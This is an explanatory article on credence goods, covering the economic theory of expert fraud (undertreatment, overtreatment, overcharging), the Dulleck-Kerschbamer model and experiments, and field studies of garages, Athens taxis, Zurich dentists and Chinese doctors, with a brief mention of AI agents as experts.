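# Credence goods and expert advisers who shape their clients' decisions

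## What makes some expert services impossible for the client to judge?

A credence good is a good or service whose buyer does not know what quality she needs and must rely on the seller's diagnosis. Car repair is the textbook example; others include medical treatment, legal work, computer repair and a taxi ride through an unfamiliar city. Economists have studied such services since the early 1970s, mostly to find out when sellers exploit the buyer's ignorance and what stops them. In this field, the expert is the seller, who both diagnoses the problem and supplies the remedy, and the client is the buyer.

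A driver might take her car to a garage because it has started to jerk when it changes gear, and be told by the mechanic that it needs a new gearbox. She knows the symptom and the price he quoted, but not the cause. Old transmission fluid or a faulty sensor can make a car jerk in much the same way as a worn-out gearbox, and the repairs differ enormously in cost. To tell the causes apart, she would need the same training and equipment she is relying on the mechanic to have.

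Suppose the driver agrees to a new gearbox, and the car comes back changing gear smoothly. It would run equally well if the old gearbox was worn out and the mechanic replaced it, if the gearbox was sound and the fluid was old but he replaced both, or if he changed only the fluid and billed her for a new gearbox. Emons (1997), in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, notes that brake shoes changed too early work as well as those changed on time, and that a patient who has lost a healthy appendix does as well as one who has lost a diseased one. Bad outcomes are ambiguous too. If the jerking returns after a month, the driver has reason to suspect the mechanic, but she can't be sure he cheated her. Similarly, a wisdom tooth that was in perfect condition at the last checkup may still start to hurt, so a toothache doesn't prove that the dentist skipped a necessary treatment.

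Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) open their survey of the field, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, with the folk advice to have the mechanic put the replaced part in the trunk of the car. An old gearbox in the trunk is good evidence that the mechanic took one out, but the driver lacks the training to tell whether it was worn. In *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation*, Bester and Dahm (2014) observe more generally that a client who can establish which service she received often still does not know whether a cheaper one would have been enough.

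### Search, experience and credence goods

The word "credence" entered economics as an addition to an older scheme. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson had sorted the qualities of products by when the buyer can find out about them, a distinction he restates in *Advertising as Information* (1974). A buyer can determine search qualities, such as the style of a dress, by inspection before she pays. She can determine experience qualities, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, only after she pays. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) also includes a simpler class of ordinary goods, such as petrol, whose characteristics everybody knows.

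The scheme matters because buyers keep sellers honest in a different way in each case. A buyer can detect a false claim about the cut of a dress by trying the dress on before paying. A false claim about tuna can succeed once, but Nelson's consumer tries several brands and then keeps buying the best one, so a producer who depends on repeat purchases has good reason to make decent tuna. This second kind of control is weaker, and it works only because buyers learn how the tuna tastes by eating it.

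Clients cannot judge the quality of many services even after using them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, called these services "credence" goods and asked how competition would affect them. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, name two ingredients in the original account. The client lacks the expertise to assess the service she needs, and it costs less for one supplier to both diagnose and repair than for two suppliers to do the jobs separately.

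The problem would be far milder if it were not cheaper to get the diagnosis and the repair from the same seller. If a diagnosis cost nothing, a driver could collect five and compare them. But a mechanic who has opened a gearbox to inspect it has already done part of the repair, and a second garage would charge her to open it again. The obstacle can be worse in medicine, where Chiu and Karni point out that a second opinion may be prohibitively expensive if the diagnosis requires an invasive procedure. So the client tends to buy the remedy from the same person who told her she needed it. Darby and Karni argued that even competing sellers would then persistently tend to prescribe services that are sufficient to solve the problem but not necessary. Later theorists found that this conclusion depends a good deal on market conditions.

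Dulleck and colleagues note in a footnote that more quality is always worth more to the buyer of an experience good, such as wine, but adds no value for the buyer of a credence good once the quality is sufficient. If a car needs only fresh fluid, a new gearbox leaves the driver with a working car, just as the fluid would have done. This is why she can learn so little from the outcome. A price list is also of little help to her. A wine drinker who knows the wines can use their prices to decide which bottle she prefers, but a driver cannot choose between two repairs this way because she does not know which one her car needs.

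### Two definitions under one name

Researchers use the term "credence good" in different ways. Dulleck and colleagues trace two strands of literature back to the 1973 paper. In the first, the client, like the driver, does not know what she needs but can observe how much the service helped her. In the second, the buyer knows what she wants but cannot observe what she got or how much it benefited her, except at great expense. The usual examples concern how something was produced: whether a farmer grew the food organically, whether a fishing crew used methods that spare dolphins, or whether the electricity came from a low-emissions plant.

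The two problems call for different remedies. An inspector who visits the farm can establish whether the carrots are organic, and one inspection serves every customer who reads the label. But a label on a new gearbox cannot show whether a particular car needed it. That depends on the car's condition, which differs from client to client, and the repair itself may destroy the evidence. Dulleck and colleagues adopt the first definition, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer did in their survey, and it is the one that suits repair, medicine and advice. A single transaction can raise both problems. For example, a driver who never sees the old gearbox is unsure what she needed and what she received.

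### Undertreatment, overtreatment and overcharging

When a client cannot check an expert's work, the expert can fail her in three ways. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) illustrates all three with the example of a leaking cooler.

Undertreatment means supplying a remedy too weak to solve the client's problem. If a car's cooler is broken and the mechanic replaces only the gasket, the leak may start again after a few days. Overtreatment means supplying a more expensive remedy than the problem requires, such as replacing the whole cooler when only the gasket is faulty. Overcharging means billing for a more expensive remedy than the one supplied, as when the mechanic replaces the gasket but bills for a new cooler.

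Economists distinguish overtreatment from overcharging, even though the driver's bill may be the same, because overtreatment wastes parts and labour while overcharging only moves money from the driver to the garage. In an invented example, a car needs a gasket, which costs the garage 50 euros in parts and labour. A new cooler costs the garage 400 euros, and it charges 500 for one. If the mechanic fits a cooler, the garage earns 100 euros, and the additional 350 euros' worth of parts and labour does the driver no extra good. If he fits the gasket and bills for a cooler, the garage earns 450 euros and nothing is wasted. Undertreatment is also wasteful, since 50 euros spent on a gasket achieves almost nothing if the car needs a cooler.

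Overcharging is therefore a pure transfer, at least at first. Dulleck and Kerschbamer add that it does damage in the long run, because people who have paid too much put off their next repair or medical checkup. At the extreme, clients who fear being overcharged stop coming and the market breaks down.

Undertreatment is easier to notice than overtreatment or overcharging. The leak tends to come back, whereas the other two leave a car that runs. Getting the old part back is a fair defence against overcharging but a poor one against overtreatment, so a dishonest garage whose customers all ask for their old parts would have reason to switch from billing for repairs it didn't do to doing unnecessary ones.

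None of these definitions requires the expert to lie. A mechanic who is bad at diagnosis may replace a sound cooler in good faith, and the driver ends up with the same unneeded cooler as if the mechanic had lied. Clients can therefore find it hard to tell incompetence from dishonesty. Dulleck and Kerschbamer leave differences in skill out of their analysis because they consider them less specific to credence goods.

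### Unequal knowledge and divided interests

Economists call it asymmetric information when one party to a deal knows something relevant that the other does not. The best-known example, which George Akerlof analysed in 1970, is the seller who knows that his used car is a bad one. Chiu and Karni distinguish this case from that of the mechanic. Akerlof's seller knows more than the buyer about the car he is selling, whereas the mechanic knows more than the client about what the client needs. Because the mechanic also sells the remedy, his diagnosis creates the demand for his own work.

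Unequal knowledge becomes harmful when the better-informed person stands to gain from a choice that is bad for the other. Economists treat this as part of a wider class of relationships in which one person, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act for her while the agent has interests of his own. Examples include an employer and a travelling salesman, or a landlord and a letting agency. Karni (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, describes fraud as a special case in which an agent misrepresents what he knows to persuade the principal to do something she would not have done if properly informed. For this to happen, both parties must have something to gain from working together, or the principal would not have come to the agent. Their interests must also conflict, and the agent must be able to use his knowledge to influence what she does.

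Repair is a simple setting because one person fills many of the roles that different people fill elsewhere. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer count mechanics, doctors, lawyers and financial advisers among the experts in credence goods markets. Their list does not include civil servants, but they cite two theoretical papers in which politicians are the experts and voters are the clients. Inside a ministry, the politician is instead the client of officials who know the issue better than he does.

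The last row of the table concerns AI agents. A language model is an AI system trained on text that answers in ordinary language, such as those behind chatbots, and an AI agent is a language model that also takes actions, such as buying, booking or running software, on someone's behalf. (The economists' "agent" is a much older term and covers anyone who acts for a principal.)

| Setting | Who diagnoses | Who decides | Who carries out | Who pays | What the client sees afterwards |
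|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | The mechanic | The driver, on the mechanic's word | The mechanic | The driver, sometimes an insurer | Whether the car runs |
| Doctor | The doctor | The patient, by giving consent | The same doctor, a hospital or a pharmacist | The patient, an insurer or the state | Whether the symptoms ease, which might have happened anyway |
| Financial adviser | The adviser | The client | The company that provides the product | The client, through fees or through commissions built into the product | The return, in which luck and quality are mixed |
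| Civil servant | Officials | The minister | Officials and public bodies | Taxpayers | What followed from the chosen option, often years later |
| AI agent | The AI agent | The user, or the AI agent within limits the user has set | The AI agent, often through other firms' services | The user or an employer, sometimes a seller or advertiser | The finished task and whatever record exists of the steps |

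### Experts and advisers

An expert, such as the mechanic, diagnoses the problem and then supplies the remedy. An adviser, such as the financial adviser, informs the client or recommends an option, but the client makes the final decision. If the adviser also acts on the client's behalf, the client is also the adviser's principal.

A driver can refuse the gearbox a mechanic proposes, just as an investor can refuse the fund a financial adviser recommends. The two experts differ in how much they still control once the client agrees. The mechanic works out of the driver's sight and still chooses what to fit and what to put on the bill. The adviser has little left to do, because the fund company takes over. He must therefore use any influence he has before the investor decides, through what he tells her and which products he mentions.

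The terms for mistreatment change when the expert is a pure adviser. He supplies no remedy, so he cannot bill for a costlier one than he supplied. "Too much" and "too little" don't fit well either, because they suit remedies that can be ranked from weak to strong, like a gasket and a cooler. A bond fund is not a weaker version of a share fund. For choices of this kind, Balafoutas and Kerschbamer speak only of mistreatment, meaning a service that does not fit the client's needs. A minister's policy options often can't be ranked this way either.

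Many people work in both roles, or move between them when the rules change. A doctor who also sells the drugs he prescribes, as doctors in Japan often do, is fully an expert. Where the law lets only pharmacies sell drugs, the same doctor is closer to an adviser. Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe that separation as a way to break the link between the prescription and the profit on the drug. One could split the garage in the same way. An inspector who charges a fixed fee and sends the driver elsewhere for the work makes money from recommending a new gearbox only if the other garage pays him for the referral.

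## When does a self-interested expert have reason to be honest?

An inspector on a fixed fee earns the same whether or not he recommends a new gearbox. The same can be true of a mechanic who also does the repairs, if his prices give him the same profit either way. Dulleck and Kerschbamer built their 2006 model to find out which prices and rules leave a purely selfish expert with no reason to cheat. In 2011 they and Matthias Sutter published an experiment in which 936 students played the model's market for money. The experiment's numbers make the model easy to follow.

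A client has a small problem or a big one, with equal chance, and doesn't know which. The cheap remedy costs the expert 2 and solves only the small problem. The costly remedy costs him 6 and solves either. The client values a solved problem at 10 and an unsolved one at 0. The expert posts a whole-number price for each remedy. The client sees the prices and decides whether to come, and she receives 1.6 if she stays away. If she comes, the expert learns which problem she has, supplies one of the remedies and charges one of the two prices. She pays even if the problem remains.

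If every client got the remedy she needed, the average cost would be 4, so each visit would create 10 − 4 = 6 on average, and the prices determine how the client and the expert share it.

### Three sets of rules

If no rules limit what the expert supplies or charges, then once the client has come, he earns most by supplying the cheap remedy and charging the higher price, whatever her problem is and whatever prices he posted. She can predict this. The cheap remedy solves her problem half the time, so it is worth 5 to her on average. She gets 1.6 by staying home, so the highest whole-number price she will accept is 3. At that price she gains 2 on average and the expert gains 1. Half of the possible total gain of 6 is lost because big problems go unsolved.

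An expert will trade at a price of 3 only if he would earn less by not trading. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), in which language models play the same game, assumes that an expert without clients earns nothing, so competing experts settle for a profit of 1. In the 2011 experiment, however, an expert without a client received 1.6. An expert who meets only one client would then rather turn her away than earn 1, and the theory predicts no trade. If clients can choose among experts, one expert can serve several of them at a profit of 1 each, which makes trade at a price of 3 worthwhile again.

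Under verifiability, the client can see which remedy she received, and the expert must charge the price he posted for it. He can no longer overcharge, but he can still supply the wrong remedy. A selfish expert will supply whichever has the larger markup. If he posts 3 for the cheap remedy and 6 for the costly one, he earns 1 on the cheap remedy and nothing on the costly one, so every client gets the cheap one and gains 2 on average. If he posts 2 and 7, he earns nothing on the cheap remedy and 1 on the costly one, so every client gets the costly one and gains 3. If he posts 3 and 7, he earns 1 either way, so he has no reason to misdiagnose anyone. A client who gets the right remedy then pays 5 on average and gains 5.

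The expert makes the same profit per client with all three price lists, but clients do best with 3 and 7, so competing experts must post equal markups or lose their clients. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that an expert without competitors would also post equal markups and be honest, because clients will pay more for a diagnosis they have reason to believe. He would charge 6 and 10 and earn 4 on every client. If clients expected to get the cheap remedy regardless of what they needed, they would pay at most 3 for it, and he would earn 1. If they expected the costly remedy regardless, they would pay at most 8, and he would earn 2.

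When both remedies carry the same markup, an expert neither loses nor gains profit by being honest. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that he then supplies the remedy the client needs, and note that a slight feeling of guilt would have the same effect. A small price change is enough to make a selfish expert dishonest. If the price of the costly remedy rises from 7 to 8, he supplies it to everyone, and if it falls to 6, he supplies it to no one.

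Under liability, the expert must solve the client's problem but may charge either price. He always charges the higher one, so that is the only price the client needs to look at. He won't overtreat, because the costly remedy would raise his costs without raising the bill, so he supplies the cheapest remedy that works. Competition pushes the higher price down to 5. The expert then earns 3 on a client with a small problem and loses 1 on a client with a big one, an average of 1, and the client keeps 5.

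Overcharging doesn't reduce efficiency here, because the client knew she would pay 5 whatever was wrong with her and came anyway. The single price works like insurance. Clients who turn out to have small problems pay part of the cost of treating those with big ones.

| Rules | What a selfish expert does | Price if experts compete | Client's average gain | Expert's average gain | Price if each client meets only one expert |
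|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Supplies the cheap remedy, charges the high price | 3 | 2 | 1 | No trade |
| Verifiability | Supplies the right remedy at its own price | 3 and 7 | 5 | 1 | 6 and 10 |
| Liability | Supplies the right remedy, charges the high price | 5 | 5 | 1 | 8 |

If both rules apply, the expert can neither undertreat nor overcharge, so the only remaining temptation is to overtreat. Any price list removes that temptation as long as the markup on the cheap remedy is at least as large as the markup on the costly one, so the prices no longer have to be exactly right. Taxi fares come close to this, because the fixed charge at the start of each ride makes two short trips more attractive to the driver than one long detour.

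### What the model takes for granted

In theory, then, liability and verifiability work equally well, and either is enough. This result depends on several assumptions, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer drop one at a time to see what goes wrong.

One assumption is that the client stays with the expert who diagnosed her. This is roughly true of a gearbox that the mechanic has already opened, but much less so of a prescription, which the patient can take elsewhere. Under verifiability, experts still have reason to be honest without this assumption, because each price is close to the cost of its remedy. Under liability, the single price cannot last without it. Suppose competing experts charge 4, which just covers their average cost, and each diagnosis costs the client 1 in time and fees. A newcomer could offer only the cheap remedy, for just under 3, and send away everyone with a big problem. Clients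 would gain by trying him first, and he would make a profit because the remedy costs him 2. The other experts would be left with the big problems, which cost 6 each to solve, and could no longer charge 4.

Asher Wolinsky analysed a market of this kind in *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services* (1993). The market ends up with some experts who do only small repairs and others who do the big ones, such as the backyard garage and the certified dealer in Wolinsky's example. Nobody cheats, because if the small garage claimed that a problem was big, the client would leave. But every client with a big problem pays for two diagnoses. In the example above, the average client spends 5.5, compared with 5 under the single price. Splitting the market this way makes sense for the newcomer only if a diagnosis is cheap, which here means less than 2.

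If experts cannot set their prices freely, dropping the same assumption can lead to outright fraud. An expert who finds a small problem can claim it is a big one. Some clients believe him and pay the high price, while others leave for a second opinion and he earns nothing. In equilibrium, the expert sometimes lies and clients sometimes leave.

The model also assumes that all clients have the same chance of a big problem and benefit equally from a solution. If some clients are more likely than others to have a big problem, an expert without competitors can earn more by posting two price lists. Low-risk clients choose the list with equal markups and get an honest diagnosis. High-risk clients choose a list that offers the costly remedy at a bargain price, and they get that remedy whether or not they need it. The expert provides needless remedies to keep low-risk clients from switching to the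 cheaper list, since most of them expect to need only the cheap remedy. If competition holds prices down to cost, experts no longer provide these needless remedies.

Clients must also know what each remedy costs the expert, or they cannot tell whether the markups are equal. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call this "obviously a very strong assumption". It is odd in a market defined by the client's ignorance, because a driver who can't tell a worn gearbox from a sound one is unlikely to know what a replacement costs the garage.

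Costs can also depend on how busy the expert is. In Emons's 1997 model, experts decide in advance whether to set up a workshop of fixed capacity, and a longer repair uses more of that capacity. If demand exceeds capacity, an expert can't sell the hours spent on a needless repair to someone else, so experts are honest only if every job earns the same profit per hour. If workshops have spare capacity, the extra hours cost nothing, so experts are honest only if long and short repairs have the same price. Clients can see how much capacity there is, and prices adjust so that experts are honest in both cases. The only waste comes from having too many or too few workshops.

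Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest that the uniform hourly rates many garages charge may be an example of equal markups. By Emons's logic, mechanics who charge by the hour have no reason to recommend unnecessary repairs when the garage is fully booked, but they do when it has spare capacity.

Finally, the expert must be able to diagnose the problem with certainty and without any effort he might be tempted to skip. In the 2011 experiment, the diagnosis was also free.

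### The experiment with 936 students

Dulleck and colleagues divided the students into groups of eight, with four experts and four clients who kept their roles for 16 rounds. The instructions described the game in full, and participants had to answer a set of control questions correctly before playing. Some groups played with liability, some with verifiability, some with both and some with neither. The experimenters also varied whether clients could choose among the four experts or met one at random, and whether they could recognise an expert they had dealt with before. This made 16 versions of the market. At the end of each round clients learned what they had earned, so they could detect undertreatment but not overtreatment.

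In the simplest versions, each client met one expert at random and could not recognise him later. The theory predicts no trade without rules and full trade with either rule. The results, in percent, were as follows.

| | No rules | Verifiability | Liability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients who traded | 45 | 50 | 82 | 82 |
| Share of the possible gain achieved | 18 | 16 | 84 | 81 |
| Undertreatment, among clients with a big problem | 53 | 60 | Ruled out | Ruled out |
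| Overtreatment, among clients with a small problem | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Overcharging, where the expert could charge too much for a cheap remedy | 88 | Ruled out | 75 | Ruled out |

Liability had nearly all of its predicted effect, while verifiability had almost none. Without liability, clients earned about 1 per round, less than the 1.6 they would have received by not trading. They learned this slowly. After the expert solved their problem, 57 percent of clients traded again in the next round, compared with 32 percent after undertreatment. Clients with a small problem could not be undertreated, so many went several rounds without a bad experience.

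Competition brought more clients into the market, mainly by lowering prices. Without rules, trade rose from 45 to 73 percent, and the price clients paid fell from about 7 to a little over 5. But experts and clients did not achieve a larger share of the possible gain, because experts often still supplied the cheap remedy to clients who needed the costly one. With liability, competition pushed experts' earnings below the 1.6 they would have had without any clients.

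Letting clients recognise experts had less effect. Without rules, trade rose to 63 percent and overcharging fell from 88 to 62 percent, but undertreatment did not change. Clients seem to have trusted experts they recognised more than they should have. Dulleck and colleagues point out that each client could remember only her own dealings with an expert, and that much of the cheating went unnoticed, which makes a good reputation less valuable. The experiment did not include public ratings, which might have worked better.

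### Why verifiability failed

Verifiability depends on equal markups to keep experts honest, but only about 4 percent of price lists had them. About 95 percent gave the cheap remedy the larger markup, and the most popular list charged 6 for the cheap remedy and 8 for the costly one. This list looks fair because, if the expert is honest, the average price is 7 and each side gains 3. But the expert earns 4 on the cheap remedy and only 2 on the costly one, so a selfish expert supplies the cheap one to everybody, and the average client loses 1. Clients who understood this incentive would not have traded, yet half the clients did.

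Even equal markups did not keep experts honest. When experts posted them under verifiability, about 40 percent of clients with small problems got the costly remedy, although this figure rests on few cases. This may be because some experts dislike earning less than their clients. Under the price list of 4 and 8, the expert earns 2 whichever remedy he supplies, while a client with a small problem gains 6 from the cheap remedy and 2 from the costly one. By supplying the costly remedy, the expert can bring her gain down to his own without earning any less himself.

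This explanation assumes that experts care about what their clients earn, whether they want them to earn more or less. Dulleck and colleagues tested it in a follow-up experiment with 128 participants. The experimenters set the prices and observed what the experts supplied. Fewer than a quarter acted as purely selfish people would. Some gave up money to help their clients, while others were willing to hurt clients who were earning more than they were, or wanted to earn more than their clients.

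The same mixture of people can explain why markets without rules did better than predicted. In theory, every expert in those markets undertreats and overcharges, so a spiteful expert can do no more damage than a selfish one, while a kind expert improves the outcome. More than a quarter of the experts there gave every client the right remedy in all 16 rounds. Under verifiability with equal markups, every expert is predicted to be honest, so kind experts can't improve the outcome but spiteful ones can make it worse.

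Liability works with both kinds of expert. It rules out undertreatment, and an expert who can overcharge has no reason to overtreat, since overtreating raises his costs without getting him more money from the client. When experts overcharged less often than the theory predicts, clients kept more of the money. Clients also had less to fear, since an expert who had to solve the problem could hardly leave them with a loss.

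Beck and colleagues (2014) had 96 car mechanics play the expert in the market designed by Dulleck and colleagues, and compared them with 140 students in the same role. Again, liability made the market more efficient and verifiability made no noticeable difference. The mechanics overtreated more than the students at first, perhaps because an unnecessary repair is safer for a real garage than an inadequate one. The gap shrank over the rounds until it was no longer statistically significant.

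### Outside the laboratory

Liability worked in the experiment partly because enforcement was perfect, as the software did not let an expert undertreat. In practice, somebody has to establish that the problem remains and that the expert is to blame. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that a poor repair may hold for a while, so the guarantee must run for some time, but the longer it runs, the harder it is to blame a breakdown on the mechanic. A long guarantee also gives the driver less reason to look after the car. In medicine, a patient knows whether she is still in pain but can't prove it to a court, and many diseases have no treatment that is sure to work.

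A fixed price without effective liability can be worse than no fixed price. American health maintenance organisations charge each member a set amount for whatever care she needs. If they are liable for failing to provide that care, they have a reason to choose the cheapest treatment that works, but otherwise the cheapest treatment is the most profitable whether it works or not. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that these organisations had sought, and sometimes obtained, relief from liability, and that patients complained of receiving inexpensive care when they needed more expensive treatment.

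Verifiability is a weaker requirement, since it is easier to show what an expert did than whether it worked. But it also requires some knowledge from the client. A driver who gets a part back has to know that it came from her car and is the part on the bill. A dental patient may not be able to tell whether she had a root canal and a crown or only the crown.

Overtreatment was rare in the experiment, but in medicine it seems to be a bigger problem than undertreatment. Dulleck and colleagues give several possible reasons. Doctors often can't set their own prices, and if the official fee makes one procedure more profitable than another, they have an incentive to recommend it. Doctors are also unsure of their diagnoses, and those who could be sued for undertreatment have a reason to overtreat. Insured patients worry less about unnecessary treatment because they don't pay for it.

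### Uncertain diagnosis and insured clients

A later experiment with 576 students in Innsbruck added uncertain diagnosis and insurance to the same kind of market. In *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets. An experiment*, Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues (2023) gave some experts a diagnosis that was always right and others one that was right 70 percent of the time. A third group could choose how accurate the diagnosis would be and paid for it themselves. Each client paid a premium for full insurance in half of the 24 rounds and paid the expert's price herself in the other half.

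Clients could see which remedy they received, and an expert who undertreated had to pay the client 50. The remedies cost the expert 20 and 60, and a solved problem was worth 150. The experimenters fixed the price of the cheap remedy at 60 and set the costly one at 80, 100 or 120. The cheap remedy had the larger markup at 80, the markups were equal at 100, and the costly remedy had the larger markup at 120.

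In this market, equal markups no longer make a selfish expert honest if the diagnosis is uncertain. Four clients in ten had a big problem. When a diagnosis that is right 70 percent of the time points to a small problem, there is still about a 22 percent chance that the problem is big, so the cheap remedy carries an expected penalty of about 11. With a markup of 40 on both remedies, the expert earns more by supplying the costly one to everybody. Lowering the price of the costly remedy from 100 to 80 cuts its markup to 20, and following the diagnosis becomes more profitable again. In line with these incentives, participants followed the diagnosis about 12 percentage points more often at a price of 80 than at 100, and about 8 points less often at 120 than at 100.

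Experts followed a perfect diagnosis 77 percent of the time and an uncertain one 70 percent of the time. Dishonesty doesn't explain all of the difference. If the diagnosis were right less than 65 percent of the time, expert and client together would do best if everyone got the costly remedy, so an expert who ignored a diagnosis that was right 70 percent of the time may just have been cautious.

When experts could choose how accurate their diagnosis would be, most bought less accuracy than they should have. A perfect diagnosis cost 10 and would have been worth the money to the expert and client together, but experts bought it only 14 percent of the time. The most common choice was 80 percent accuracy, which cost 3.6. Experts who cared more about their clients' earnings, as measured in a separate test, tended to buy more. In this setting, an expert can fail a client without lying, by buying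 too little accuracy.

Insurance made experts a little more careless. They followed the diagnosis 72 percent of the time when the client was insured and 76 percent when she was not, and they bought no accuracy in 21 percent of cases with insurance and 16 percent without. But insured clients traded 98 percent of the time, compared with a little under 90 percent for the uninsured. Balafoutas and colleagues estimate that the additional trade outweighed the worse treatment and raised the share of the possible gain achieved by 5 to 9 percentage points.

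That estimate counts only what the expert and the client earned, leaving out the insurer's gains or losses. The experimenters had used a pilot session to find a premium at which the insurer would break even, but if the insurer lost money in the main experiment, the estimate overstates the benefit. The insurance also covered the remedy but not the diagnosis, so an expert who diagnosed more carefully did so at his own expense.

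## How often do mechanics and doctors mislead clients who cannot check?

Experimenters in a laboratory market assign each client's problem, so they know which remedy she needs, but in a real garage or surgery often only the expert knows. To count how often experts mislead clients there, economists send in someone who poses as an ordinary client and records what the expert recommends and charges. They may loosen a part in a computer beforehand, or have several dentists examine the same patient.

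### Garages, taxis and dentists

Schneider (2012) had researchers pose as ordinary motorists and take a car with known defects to garages. The mechanics often left needed repairs undone, and more than half of the repairs they did were unnecessary, as Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report. That share is close to an older US Department of Transportation estimate for car repairs nationwide. A mechanic who only wants money has little reason to skip a repair he could charge for, so some of these mechanics were probably just bad at finding faults.

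A taxi ride is easier to judge than a repair if the passenger knows the city and the tariff. Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013) varied how much passengers in Athens seemed to know about the city and the tariff. Three experimenters went to the same taxi stand and took taxis one after another to the same destination. The first named the destination in Greek. The second also spoke Greek, but asked whether the driver knew the place and said he was not familiar with the city. The third said the same as the second, but in English. Taxi tariffs are identical across Greece, so a driver would expect a Greek from another town to know the tariff but not the route, and a foreigner to know neither.

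The experimenters took 348 rides on 16 routes and recorded each one with a GPS logger. Drivers took detours about twice as long with both kinds of stranger as with locals. They overcharged 23 percent of the foreigners but only 6 percent of the Greek speakers. Overcharging added about 3 euros to the fare, whereas the average detour added less than 1 euro. In a later survey of such experiments, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), two of the experimenters, note that 77 percent of the foreigners were not overcharged, even though the driver was unlikely to meet them again and could have kept every extra euro.

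Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent one man in his twenties to 180 dentists in the canton of Zurich. He had slight decay between two teeth, limited to the enamel. Swiss guidelines advise against filling such decay, and four dentists who examined him beforehand independently agreed that he needed no treatment. He showed the same X-ray at every visit. Fifty of the 180 dentists, or 28 percent, recommended at least one filling, at a median cost of 444 Swiss francs. An unnecessary filling can also make later decay more likely.

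The 50 dentists proposed between one and six fillings each, on 13 different teeth in all. The four reference dentists thought the case left hardly any room for error. But the disagreement suggests that some of the 50 misread the X-ray, since a dentist who only wants to sell a filling can point to the decay that shows on it.

Other dentists may have recommended unnecessary treatment because they had time to fill. The chance of an unnecessary recommendation fell by more than 1 percentage point for each additional day that a new patient had to wait for an appointment. This is what Emons's model predicts for experts with spare capacity. But the wait could also reflect the dentist's quality. A dentist may have free appointments because former patients thought he was bad.

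### Do doctors create demand for their own work?

Health economists call treatment that patients accept only because they know less than the doctor "supplier-induced demand". Early researchers found that surgeons perform more operations in places with more surgeons. They argued that each surgeon there has fewer patients who need surgery and makes up for it by operating on others. But the pattern could also arise because surgeons settle where more people need surgery.

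Gottschalk and colleagues found that the number of dental practices within 500 metres made no significant difference to how often a dentist overtreated. A dentist with many competitors close by can still be fully booked, so the number of nearby practices is a poor guide to how much spare time he has.

Changes in what doctors earn from a treatment are more revealing. In the 1970s, American women began having fewer children, and obstetricians made up part of the lost income by performing more caesareans, which paid better than normal births. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite a large increase in MRI scans among American doctors who had bought their own scanners and could bill for the scans. Some of these doctors may have bought a scanner because they already planned to order more scans, so the purchase may not explain the whole increase.

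### Gain, error and kindness

A dentist may recommend an unnecessary filling because he wants the money, has misread the X-ray, or prefers to be cautious. Experimenters can separate these causes by keeping the problem the same and changing something about the client that should affect some causes but not others. For example, Athens taxi drivers overcharged foreigners more often. Honest mistakes can't explain this difference, because the tariff is no harder to apply when the passenger speaks English.

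Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) ran a similar test with insurance. They had computers repaired in Austrian shops and told some of the shops that an insurer would pay. The average bill was about 70 euros without insurance and more than 80 percent higher with it, mainly because shops replaced parts unnecessarily and billed for hours they had not worked. Kindness can't explain the false hours, since they did nothing for the client. In the researchers' survey, repair shops mainly attributed the higher bills to insured customers worrying less about the cost. In another experiment, taxi drivers in Athens overcharged 37 percent of passengers who said their employer would reimburse them, compared with 20 percent of the others.

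In medicine, kindness is a more plausible explanation, because a more expensive drug may be better. A considerate doctor might prescribe the cheap drug to a patient who pays for it herself and the better one to a patient with insurance. *Overtreatment and benevolent provider moral hazard* (Lagarde and Blaauw, 2022), a study of South African doctors, refers to this motive in its title. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care over costs that somebody else bears. Here the doctor spends the insurer's money less carefully to benefit the patient, and his prescription can look the same as one written for profit. A doctor can also have both motives. Japanese doctors who sell drugs tend to prescribe those with larger markups, but they also give up some profit to save their patients money.

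Lu (2014), in *Insurance coverage and agency problems in doctor prescriptions*, designed an experiment in Beijing to distinguish considerate doctors from selfish ones. Hospitals there could sell drugs for 15 percent more than they paid, and doctors' pay often depended on their own hospital's revenue. Two testers visited doctors at top-rated hospitals on behalf of a relative in another region, a common practice in China. They said that the relative either had government insurance or had none, and that he would buy the drugs either at the hospital or elsewhere. If he bought them elsewhere, the doctor earned nothing from the prescription.

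Lu found that when doctors would get a share of the drug sale, they wrote prescriptions that cost 43 percent more for insured patients than for uninsured ones. When they would not, insurance made no difference. This pattern fits selfish doctors better than considerate ones, who would have prescribed more expensive drugs to insured patients regardless of where they bought them.

One of the two invented patients also had slightly raised triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. Under medical guidelines, his level was too low to justify a drug, given the side effects, but a layman reading the test results might well think he needed one. Doctors who stood to gain prescribed unneeded drugs to 64 percent of insured patients and 40 percent of uninsured ones. Lu was one of the two testers, so she knew what result to hope for, but both testers had memorised a script and described the illnesses in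 numbers.

Lu's comparison explains why insured patients got more, but some of the unneeded drugs for uninsured patients could still have been mistakes. Currie, Lin and Meng (2014) tested the doctors' beliefs more directly. They sent students who claimed to have mild flu symptoms to Chinese doctors and varied the doctors' financial incentive, what the doctors thought the patient wanted, and whether the patient gave them a small gift, such as a pen. Doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics when they had less to gain from the sale. If they had prescribed the drugs because they thought patients needed them, it would not have mattered who sold them. The gift also reduced prescriptions, which suggests that these doctors knew antibiotics were not in the patient's interest and could be persuaded to care about that interest.

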